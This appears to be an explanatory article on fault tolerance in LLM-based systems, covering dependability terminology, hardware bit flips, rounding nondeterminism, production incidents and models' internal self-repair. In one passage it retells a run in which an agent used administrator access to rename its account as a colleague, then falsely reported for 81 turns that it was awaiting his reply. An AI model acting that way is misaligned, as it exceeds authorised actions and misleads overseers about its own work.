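# Fault tolerance in AI systems built on large language models

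## What counts as a fault when the component is a language model?

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep delivering acceptable service while some of its parts are faulty. Antonín Svoboda built SAPO, the first known fault-tolerant computer, in Czechoslovakia in 1951. It used voting to catch memory errors. Engineers later developed more elaborate designs for space probes, aircraft and nuclear plants. Those designs assume that somebody can state what each part should do, and that spare parts will not all fail in the same way at once.

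A large language model is a program that continues a text one fragment at a time, using patterns from its training data. Developers now build these models into longer pipelines that search the web, run code, keep notes and exchange messages with other models. They call such a system an agent when the model chooses its own next actions. A fault in a pipeline may be a flipped bit on a chip, but it may also be a mistaken line of reasoning or a false report from another agent.

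Long tasks make the problem worse. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a familiar calculation in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. If a task requires N steps and each is independently correct with probability 0.99, the chance that all are correct is 0.99^N, which drops below one half at 69 steps. They treat this only as a baseline. Real steps are not independent, and a run that can recover from an error may still succeed.

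### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that everyday speech mixes up. A failure is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can cause an error, which can in turn cause a failure, but neither step is certain. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. An error may never cause a failure if the service doesn't need the affected part of the state, or if a later operation overwrites the error before anyone notices.

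Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a case that includes every step of the chain. Claude Code, a programming assistant, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history. In March 2026, its engineers tried to make old sessions cheaper to resume by having the software delete that reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn.

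The bug was the fault. It lay dormant in every session that never went idle for an hour, which helps explain why code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use all missed it. Once a session had been idle that long, the fault became active and produced an error in the session's history, which kept the model's edits and commands but lost the reasons for them. The failure was the forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool that users saw when the model continued from that history. A session that ended before the missing reasoning mattered would have contained the error but no failure.

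The chain also repeats at every boundary inside a system, because one component's failure is a fault for the component that depends on it. What counts as a fault therefore depends on where one draws the boundary. When a model call returns a wrong answer, this is a failure if the system is the model alone, but a fault if the system is the whole pipeline. The fault becomes an error when the surrounding software copies the answer into a plan.

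Looking for a further fault inside the model often turns up nothing. No bit flipped, the code ran as written, and the weights are what training produced. The word "hypothesized" in the definition allows for this, since naming the fault is partly a judgement about where it is useful to stop looking for further causes. Wang and colleagues, who apply the same vocabulary to agents, accordingly define a fault as a *candidate* cause.

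### Four responses

Engineers have four classical ways of dealing with errors.

- **Masking** hides an error by redundancy, so that the result stays correct without a separate repair. Three processors compute the same value, for instance, and a two-to-one vote discards the odd one out.
- **Detection** signals that the state has deviated. A detector can go wrong in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by staying silent.
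- **Recovery** replaces the erroneous state with a usable one, either by restoring an earlier saved state (rollback) or by moving forward to a new state from which work can continue.
- **Graceful degradation** delivers reduced but still acceptable service, such as slow service or emergency functions only.

Masking alone can conceal a gradual loss of spares until the last one fails, so practical designs combine it with detection. How well masking works also depends on what the copies have in common. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies as protection against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. For repeatable design flaws, they require separately designed versions, because every identical copy contains the same flaw. Copies of one language model share all their weights, so they are close to the second case.

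The meaning of "compensation" has changed since 2004. In the older taxonomy, it means the redundancy that allows errors to be masked. Wang and colleagues follow database practice and use it for a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund after a payment. Work on agents now usually uses the term in this second sense.

### From prompt to action

A language model is stored as a collection of numbers called weights, with tens to hundreds of billions of them in current models. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model receives text as tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words.

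*LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) divides request handling into two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one, known as keys and values, in the KV cache. In the second, decoding, the model produces the reply one token at a time. Each pass uses all the model's weights and reads the cached keys and values instead of recomputing them. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and can take up tens of gigabytes for one long session. Because the server must keep the cache from one token to the next, the cache is another possible source of faults.

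The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random, a step called sampling. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours probable tokens; at zero, the software should always choose the most probable one. Another common setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. If four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and the threshold is 0.95, the first three, which add up to 0.98, stay in the draw and the fourth is excluded. Typical thresholds are higher; Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999. The chosen token becomes part of the input for every later token, so an unlucky draw early in a reply can affect the rest of it.

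The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds the prompt, runs tools, stores state and controls when the process stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It assembles instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder. For a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of such calls.

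Codex sends the entire history with each model call. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation. But every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens in one call, and a long task would eventually reach it. Before that happens, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing it with a shorter list of items meant to represent what has happened so far. Many agents also keep notes in files or databases that outlast the session.

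### Inconsistent state at four levels

A pipeline's internal state is everything it holds between input and result, from values on the chip to messages between agents. The state is inconsistent when two parts that should agree do not. Yesterday's plan and today's revision can differ without making the state inconsistent, as long as the pipeline treats only one of them as current.

Rounding differences, like flipped bits, can make two calculations disagree. In an incident that Anthropic describes, its models computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format on Google's TPU chips, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token disagreed, and sometimes that token was excluded from sampling. Engineers had patched a symptom in December 2024. When they fixed the precision problem in August 2025 and removed the patch,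 they exposed a second bug that the patch had accidentally masked, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

A language model's reasoning text can contradict itself even when every calculation on the chip runs correctly. For example, a model planning a journey might write that the first train arrives at 15:00 and, two lines later, choose a connection that leaves at 14:50.

Stored memory and plans can contain faults. Wang and colleagues mention a summary that changes "not checked" to "verified". The summary then contradicts the original log, and after compaction the model may have only the summary to work from. A plan can also be faulty, for example if it calls for opening a file that the latest tool result reported missing.

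**Messages between agents.** Wang and colleagues retell a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for Alex's reply. Its working notes were written on the assumption that it had asked Alex, although the message log showed that nobody had.

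Errors also spread between levels. A missing token can change a word of reasoning, which changes a summary, which another agent then receives as fact. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a large empirical study of agent software, reports that failures rarely stay within a single component.

### Inconsistent is not the same as wrong

If two parts of a state contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but parts that agree can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a worker model and a judge model that agree on an outdated answer because both relied on the same stale source. Comparing the two models will not reveal the error, so someone has to check a source that neither of them used.

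The opposite case, in which a model makes an error but still answers correctly, is just as common. A model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, checks by adding 340 and 68, and gives the user the correct answer, 408, though the contradiction remains in its text. Such recovery helps users but makes the fault harder to find. Anthropic names Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes as one reason its evaluations did not pick up the bugs of 2025.

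Consistency is still worth checking, because the check does not require knowing the right answer. It can also find many errors. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed agent runs, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. However, a contradiction does not show which of the two parts to trust.

### Where ordinary software gives little guidance

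Unlike a sorting routine, a task such as "Summarise this contract for a busy client" has no exact specification, so two competent lawyers might disagree about whether a given summary fails. This problem is older than language models. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that a service can match its written specification and still be unacceptable, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

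Such disputes are routine with language models. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the interface look frozen. The software worked as its designers intended, but users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and on April 7 the company reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff. The 2004 taxonomy classifies this as a deliberate fault without malice, a kind that people often recognise only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

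Wang and colleagues define faults somewhat more exactly by writing an agent's task as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is a goal condition, I is a set of invariants that must hold throughout, A is a set of authorised actions, and B is a budget. In the Alex Turner run, G required a copy of the code and a running server, and A did not include changes to the user directory. Renaming the account therefore violated the specification, and would have done so even if the agent had reached its goal. This method works well for permissions and budgets but helps much less with the quality of a summary, because somebody still has to write the goal condition.

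Faults in a language model can also be hard to reproduce. Engineers distinguish solid faults, which they can trigger at will, from elusive ones, which come and go. Sampling makes intermittent errors normal, so a wrong answer may disappear on the second attempt even though nobody has repaired anything. This makes retrying an attractive remedy, but it also makes real faults harder to detect. In both the 2025 and 2026 incidents, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

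A retry can also do damage, such as charging a customer twice. Conventional payment software prevents this by attaching a key to each request so that the server recognises a repeat. An agent's model, however, may write the request differently when it retries. A key derived from the new request may then not match the first one, and the server may treat the retry as a new payment.

Finally, a stored record can be wrong even when its bits are intact. Conventional systems use a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, to detect whether the stored bits have changed. If an agent misreads a budget of 14,000 as 40,000 and saves the figure, the checksum will pass every time. Judging whether the figure is correct requires knowing where it came from and what it means, which can't be determined from the bits alone. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that an agent's memory store each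 fact with its source version, the time of observation, its uncertainty and the conclusions that depend on it, so that changing the fact also invalidates those conclusions.

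## What do hardware faults and rounding differences do to a model's output?

A checksum can show that a stored file has changed, but it helps less with the billions of intermediate numbers that a chip produces while running a model, because there is no reference copy to compare them with. A cosmic-ray particle that strikes the chip, or a transistor that switches too slowly at low voltage, can change one of these numbers without triggering an error report, which engineers call silent data corruption. Even chips that are working correctly can produce slightly different results for the same calculation, because they round at different points in it.

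### One flipped bit

The damage depends on which bit flips. Float16, a common 16-bit format, stores a number as one sign bit, five exponent bits for its scale and ten fraction bits for its exact value at that scale. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 32,768, because that bit changes the scale by a factor of 2^16. The same flip turns 1.586 into NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

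A model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by matrices of weights. Yang's *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models* uses four-by-four matrices to show how a NaN spreads. If it starts in one activation, the next multiplication fills that token's row with NaNs but doesn't affect the other tokens. If it starts in a weight, the first multiplication puts a NaN into every token's row, and the next one fills every row with NaNs.

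Each layer also writes to the KV cache, so a momentary fault in a calculation can leave an error that the model reads for every later token. A wrong token likewise persists, because it stays in the input after the fault has passed.

A fault can produce a wrong answer that looks ordinary. In one of Yang's examples, a model was asked for the weight of a bag with 25 chocolate bars and 80 candied apples, and the correct answer was 2,600 grams. After an injected fault, the model wrote "5 bars" instead of 25, made no further mistake, and arrived at 1,800. Another faulty run produced only a long row of exclamation marks, which a simple filter could catch, though it would miss the incorrect weight.

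### Injecting faults on purpose

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) built a fault-injection tool called LLMFI and used it on three open-weight models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. They ran thirteen tasks and flipped a single bit in each trial, in either an activation (a computation fault) or a stored weight (a memory fault). The flip occurred while the model was processing the prompt, producing the first token of its answer, or producing a later token. The table shows average accuracy (%) over the three models on three of the tasks, with computation faults before the slash and memory faults after it.

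| Task | No fault | Prompt | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.71 | 82.81 / 82.05 | 79.47 / 83.12 | 83.71 / 83.71 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.22 | 60.39 / 59.29 | 59.97 / 59.02 | 60.47 / 60.23 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43 | 40.18 / 38.23 | 38.48 / 37.43 | 41.99 / 41.85 |

A single bit flip usually does little harm, and flips during the prompt or the first token do more harm than later ones. This difference is partly due to the experiment's design. In a yes/no task the first token is the answer, so a later fault can't change the score. In the programming task, Huang and colleagues introduced the fault at a random step out of as many as 512, often after a short program had ended. In school mathematics, where the answer comes at the end of a calculation, scores differ by little more than a point between stages.

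Faults reduce accuracy far more at some later tokens than at others. When Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step of one mathematics answer, accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to ten points at two of them. They suspect that these two steps produce numbers in the calculation, while a word such as "the" can change without affecting the result.

The position of the flipped bit affected accuracy more than anything else. In Microsoft's model, flipping the top exponent bit reduced accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 62.79%, while flips at every other position left it above 80%. Flips placed directly in the KV cache reduced accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, by less than one percentage point on average, but the effect varied greatly between layers. Accuracy was 82.50% with the flip in layer 8's part of the cache and 73.33% with it in layer 9's.

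Many servers have memory with error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to repair a single flipped bit, so some of these memory faults would do no harm in practice. This ECC can't repair two flips in the same weight. Huang and colleagues also tested that case on Microsoft's model, and the second flip lowered average accuracy over the thirteen tasks from 63.97% to 61.92%.

LLMFI changes only the numbers in the model, and such changes seldom stop a program. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in individual GPU instructions, including those that calculate memory addresses. They tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights and counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or if any output token changed. One flip made 21.7% of runs abnormal, and eight flips made 85.6% abnormal. If the flips acted independently, eight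 would make 1 − (1 − 0.217)^8, or about 86%, of runs abnormal, which is almost exactly the measured rate.

As the flips accumulated, crashes became the most common outcome. Crashes are easier to handle than silent corruption because the surrounding software detects them and can send the request to another machine. Silent corruption came mainly from flips in the top exponent bit of a 32-bit register, which changed the output in up to 24.2% of runs, compared with roughly 1% or fewer for flips in the lower and middle bits. In one run that Chai and colleagues traced instruction by instruction, flipping the top exponent bit turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37.

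Studies disagree about which parts of a model most need protection. Huang and colleagues found the last three or four layers the most vulnerable. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, found the earlier layers more vulnerable, and Chai and colleagues found a different pattern in each family of models. Studies also disagree about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Huang and colleagues found them more robust to memory faults on multiple-choice questions, since a flipped bit in an unused weight has no effect. Yang found them more vulnerable on such questions, because a flipped bit in the part that selects the weights can make it select the wrong ones. A developer would therefore have to test the particular model in use.

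### From one flip to many

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped each bit of a model's weights with the same probability, the bit error rate, which they gradually raised from 10^-12 to 10^-4. They sorted the corrupted outputs into four kinds: malformed tokens, drift into another language, faulty reasoning in correct grammar, and replies that break off early.

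At low fault rates, faulty reasoning was the most common failure. In competition mathematics, language drift and incomplete replies appeared as the rate rose, and malformed tokens became the main failure at the highest rates. In programming, the change was abrupt, and above a rate of 10^-9 every corrupted output consisted of malformed tokens. The two tests used different models, so the difference may be due as much to the models as to the tasks.

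Seven billion 16-bit weights contain 1.12 × 10^11 bits. At a bit-flip rate of 10^-9, about 112 of them flip, including around seven top exponent bits. Unsurprisingly, the output collapses soon afterwards. At 10^-12, about nine trials in ten contain no flip, so some of the faulty reasoning at the lowest rates may be mistakes the models would make without any flips.

It is much harder to say how often flips occur in working data centres. For memory with error correction, Wen and colleagues cite a range of 10^-12 to 10^-11 from a field study published in 2009. For the small, fast memory on the chip, they give 10^-10 to 10^-8. Neither range comes with a time span, so nobody can convert it into faults per day for a fleet of AI chips. The injection studies measure the harm a flip does once it happens, so an operator would still need the fleet's own records to judge how much protection is worth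 buying.

### Checking a multiplication

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, which can be checked with little extra computation. Suppose the rows of A hold the activations of two tokens and W holds the weights. With semicolons separating rows, let A = [1 2; 3 4] and W = [5 6; 7 8]. Their product is Y = [19 22; 43 50]. The check has three steps.

1. Add up the columns of A, which gives 4 and 6.
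2. Multiply these sums by W: 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62, and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.
3. Add up the columns of Y, which should give the same two numbers: 19 + 43 = 62, and 22 + 50 = 72.

If a flip turns the 22 into 86, the second column adds up to 136, which is 64 too much. The same method works for rows. The rows of W add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of Y should add up to 41 and 93, but the first now adds up to 105, which is also 64 too much. The error must be in the first row and second column, and subtracting 64 from that entry corrects it. Engineers call this method algorithm-based fault tolerance.

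The check can't detect a weight that was corrupted before the multiplication started. If a flip in memory has already turned the weight 8 into 9, the expected column sums match the actual ones, at 62 and 78, and the check passes. To detect the change, the software would need row sums of W that it stored before the flip. Real calculations also involve rounding, so the expected and actual sums rarely match exactly. The software therefore has to allow some tolerance, and it misses errors smaller than that.

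Checking every multiplication also adds memory traffic, which already limits how fast models produce text. Huang and colleagues therefore propose checking only the layers that keep or reduce the number of activations per token, where bit flips did more harm in their tests. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering a little under a third of the multiplication work. However, they estimated the overhead by counting operations rather than timing it.

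Running chips at a lower voltage saves energy but causes occasional timing faults. An ordinary checksum system would repeat the calculation after each fault. ReaLM, a design by Xie and colleagues, avoids repeating calculations for harmless errors. It adds a small circuit that counts only errors above a certain size and triggers a repeat only when there are too many.

In a simulation of a model with 1.3 billion weights running at 0.72 volts instead of the normal 0.9, unprotected faults in one component raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 18.54. With ReaLM's protection, the rise was 0.29. The protection circuit adds 1.42% to chip area and 1.79% to power use, as estimated from a computer-generated layout rather than measured on a finished chip.

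ReaLM used 23% less energy than the best earlier methods in this case, but only about 3% less for components that feed directly into normalisation. Normalisation rescales all of a token's activations by their average and spread, so one huge value distorts all the others. ReaLM also does little for a server that produces text for one request at a time, because that work usually runs on a different part of the chip.

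### Clipping and repeating

Since the worst flips produce enormous numbers, software can also catch them by their size. It records the smallest and largest activations that each layer produces in normal use, and replaces any value outside that range. In Yang's example, the normal range is −2 to 6, a flip turns a 1 into a 9, and the software sets it to 0, which is still wrong but much closer to the true value. The software would have missed the flip if it had produced a 5, because 5 is within the normal range.

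Recording the ranges in advance takes a lot of work. FT2, a method by Yang and colleagues, records them while the model produces the first token, widens them a little and applies them to the rest of the answer. It protects only layers with no later step to dampen extreme values in their output. Across seven models, FT2 reduced silent data corruption by 92.92% on average and increased running time by 3.42%.

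FT2 leaves the first token unprotected, although Huang and colleagues found that token the most vulnerable to computation faults. That choice can still be right for long answers, because generating the first token takes only a small part of the total time, so few faults will occur then. With a long prompt and a one-word answer, however, most of the time goes into the stage that FT2 doesn't protect.

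Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice. After processing the prompt, the software keeps the KV cache, runs the last prompt token through the model again and compares the two results. If they differ, it discards the work and starts over. This caught 82.20% of the harmful faults and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. Most of the faults it missed had damaged the KV cache. Both attempts read the same damaged cache, so they could produce the same wrong token.

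Protection against faults can also reduce overall accuracy more than the faults would. Huang and colleagues tried 8-bit integers in one vulnerable type of layer, because integers have no exponent bits to flip. On ARC, accuracy under faults rose from 81.76% to 83.01%, but accuracy without faults fell from 85.20% to 84.39%. The gain of 1.25 points outweighs the loss of 0.81 only if faults affect more than 39% of requests, which is far above any plausible rate for a working server.

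### When healthy chips disagree

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 in bfloat16. Just above 1, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again.

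A GPU splits the long sums in a matrix multiplication among many parallel units. How it splits them depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch (the group of requests that a server processes together). The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the service is busy. Batch invariance means that a request's result stays the same, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch. Standard GPU libraries do not guarantee it.

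Rounding differences usually change the text only where two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured such shifts in four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A long chain of reasoning gives rounding differences more chances to change a token.

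Yuan and colleagues ran four models on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. They set the temperature to zero, so each model should have given the same text on all twelve. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bfloat16, accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations, or about 2.7 problems. The standard deviation of its answer length was more than 9,000 tokens. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.04 points.

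Using 32-bit numbers (float32) removed most of the variation. Only 2.2% of the MATH500 answers diverged between configurations, compared with more than 90% in bfloat16. But float32 does not solve the problem of flipped bits, because it has as many exponent bits as bfloat16. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered better from flips in float16 than in float32, and worst in bfloat16.

These standard deviations measure how much the results vary, and they don't show that rounding makes a model worse on average. But rounding differences can make faults harder to detect. Classical systems often find a faulty copy by comparing its output bit by bit with the outputs of other copies, but two healthy servers running the same language model can fail this comparison. A check that generates the first token twice could also raise false alarms when two candidate tokens are nearly tied.

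### What determinism costs

Running a model entirely in float32 doubles its memory use and running time compared with bfloat16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each matrix to 32 bits just before using it. It needs 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. LayerCast reduces rounding differences but does not control the order of addition. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested LayerCast's method on seven multiplications, and their three GPU types did not all produce identical bits on any of them.

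To control the order, programmers have to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for each operation. Cooper and colleagues report that batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, make matrix multiplication about 20% slower and give identical results only on the same type of GPU. Their system, ReproFuse, divides each sum based only on the size of the matrices and always adds the parts in the same order. All seven multiplications then matched on all three types of GPU, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. ReproFuse does not cover attention, the step that reads the KV cache, so some differences could remain.

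LLM-42, another system that Cooper and colleagues describe, first generates text with fast, ordinary kernels, which allow rounding differences. It regularly repeats the work with deterministic kernels and rolls back if the results differ. Only requests that need reproducible output require this extra work.

Some differences that look like rounding effects come from changes in the prompt. The standard prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2 models inserts the current date. When test runs continued past midnight, Cooper and colleagues saw divergence of up to 37.60% between GPUs that came only from the changed date. They therefore fixed the date for all their reported experiments.

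### Degraded output without a crash

Ordinary software bugs can cause the same symptoms as a damaged chip. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September and made Claude's answers worse while the servers kept running. Fixing the precision mismatch had exposed one of them, the bug in finding the most probable tokens.

From August 5, another bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a context window of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but after a routine load-balancing change on August 29, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Because the routing software tended to send a user's later requests to the same kind of server, some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints hard to reconcile.

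Anthropic introduced the remaining bug, a configuration mistake on TPU servers, on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The bit flips that Huang and colleagues injected also made DeepSeek's model switch from English to Chinese. An engineer can't tell from the text alone whether a configuration mistake or a bit flip caused the error.

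Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations containing the bad replies. The company corrected the routing and reversed the configuration change. It also replaced its fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact but slightly less efficient one, and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

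## How much internal damage does a trained model correct by itself?

Most single bit flips in the injection experiments left the model's answer unchanged, although nobody had designed the models to tolerate them. Many of those flips were too small to matter. But researchers have also removed large, useful parts of a model and found less damage than they expected, because later parts changed their output and made up for some of the loss. Models can also recover from damaged prompts and from mistakes in their written reasoning. How much they recover depends heavily on the kind of damage and the difficulty of the task.

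### A running total

Later layers can make up for earlier ones because every layer adds its results to the same running total. Researchers call this total the residual stream. It is the list of activations that the model carries for each token from one layer to the next. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the stream after layer l as

z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the output of the layer's attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) is the output of its MLP, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

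Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too, as long as the rescaling stays the same. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a layer adds to a token's logit, which they call the layer's direct effect. They can also remove the layer, run the rest of the model and measure how much the logit changes, which is the total effect.

Suppose the logit of "baseball" is 8.0. One attention layer contributes 2.0, a later attention layer 0.5, a late MLP −1.0 and everything else 6.5. Removing the first of these layers would lower the logit to 6.0 if no other part reacted. But if the later attention layer's contribution rises to 1.3 and the MLP's weakens to −0.4, the logit is 7.4. The direct effect is 2.0 and the total effect is 0.6, so the model has made up for 70% of the loss. The odds of "baseball" against a rival token whose logit has not changed fall by a factor of 1.8, rather than the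 7.4 expected if no other part had reacted.

### Cutting out a layer

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test on a 32-layer model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at a time with the output the same layer had produced for a different prompt. The replacement output looked normal but carried the wrong information.

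In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs also reacted. Many of them lower the logit of the model's top token in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the replacement. The two reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

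The model compensated much less well for damage to its earliest layers. These layers add almost nothing to the logit directly, but removing one still lowered it a lot because later layers depend on their output. Late in the model, few layers remain to compensate for damage, and for every layer past layer 13, the repair was incomplete on average.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed only single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They tested models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. The models compensated to some degree for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes a model made up for almost nothing, and sometimes it overcompensated and predicted the right token better without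 the head. For some heads, the direct effect did not predict how much the logit would change. An average of 70% is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a model will repair on any single request.

### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair is a side effect of LayerNorm, which divides the whole stream by a measure of its overall size before the model calculates the logits. Useful parts often push the stream in the same direction, so removing one makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which makes every remaining contribution larger.

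For example, suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the removed head supplied 0.5. If the smaller divisor increases everything else by 2%, the remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the model has reacted. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. The offset also depends on how the experimenter removes the head. For one head in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, replacing its output with its output from unrelated text reduced the divisor on about 91% of the tokens they examined, while replacing it with zeros reduced the divisor on all of them.

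This mechanism helps when a contribution goes missing, but it does harm when a fault produces a huge value, because normalisation then shrinks every other contribution. Experiments that remove parts of a model therefore can't predict the effects of the worst bit flips.

Rushing and Nanda call the other mechanism anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron, a single unit in an MLP, responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can provide much of this compensation. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the helpful neurons change from prompt to prompt, so an engineer could not protect this backup by protecting one fixed set of neurons. In the 160-million-weight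 Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined.

Nobody knows why models can compensate for a missing layer, since no layer goes missing in normal use. Earlier researchers suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the model so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favor models that can cope.

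Rushing and Nanda offer a different explanation, in which many layers each refine a rough guess at the next token. If one head fails to do a job, the signal that the job is needed stays in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. In GPT-2, heads that other researchers had classified as backups for copying names also copy names in ordinary text, which fits this idea. But heads with very basic jobs, such as looking up the previous token, do not seem to have replacements.

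### Damaged prompts

A fault can also come from outside the model, for instance when a scanner misreads a page or a tool returns garbled text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied this, beginning with small models that they trained to continue uncorrupted number sequences. They then tested the models by replacing some of the numbers, so that 82, 91, 101 might become 82, 0, 101, and checking whether the models still predicted the right next number.

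The larger model, which has ten layers, was right 99.9% of the time on intact sequences. Its accuracy fell to 94.9% when zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, to 67.0% at 30%, and to 22.6% at 50%.

Garg and Beck call this recovery spontaneous, but the task makes it easier. Two neighbouring numbers are enough to work out a constant step, so a sequence of 40 or more numbers contains far more information than the model needs. Garg and Beck also trained the model with dropout, which gave it practice with missing internal values, though not with corrupted sequences.

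Rerunning the corrupted sequence with the correct activations restored at chosen positions showed where the recovery happens. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the result about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the useful information had moved away from the corrupted positions, so restoring intact ones had more effect. Near the end, almost everything depended on the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Making all eight attention heads in one layer ignore the content of the text left accuracy almost unchanged, at an average over the ten layers of 95.3%, 65.0% and 22.5% for the three corruption rates. These averages could, however, hide one layer that matters.

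Garg and Beck then tested five ready-made models with 1 to 32 billion weights on science, common-sense and reading questions. Deleting words or replacing them with words such as "the" and "of" did the most harm. Scrambling the letters inside words did less, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least. Performance fell most on the reading questions. In the multiple-choice tasks, the answer options were left intact, so a model could still sometimes guess the right one after losing most of the question.

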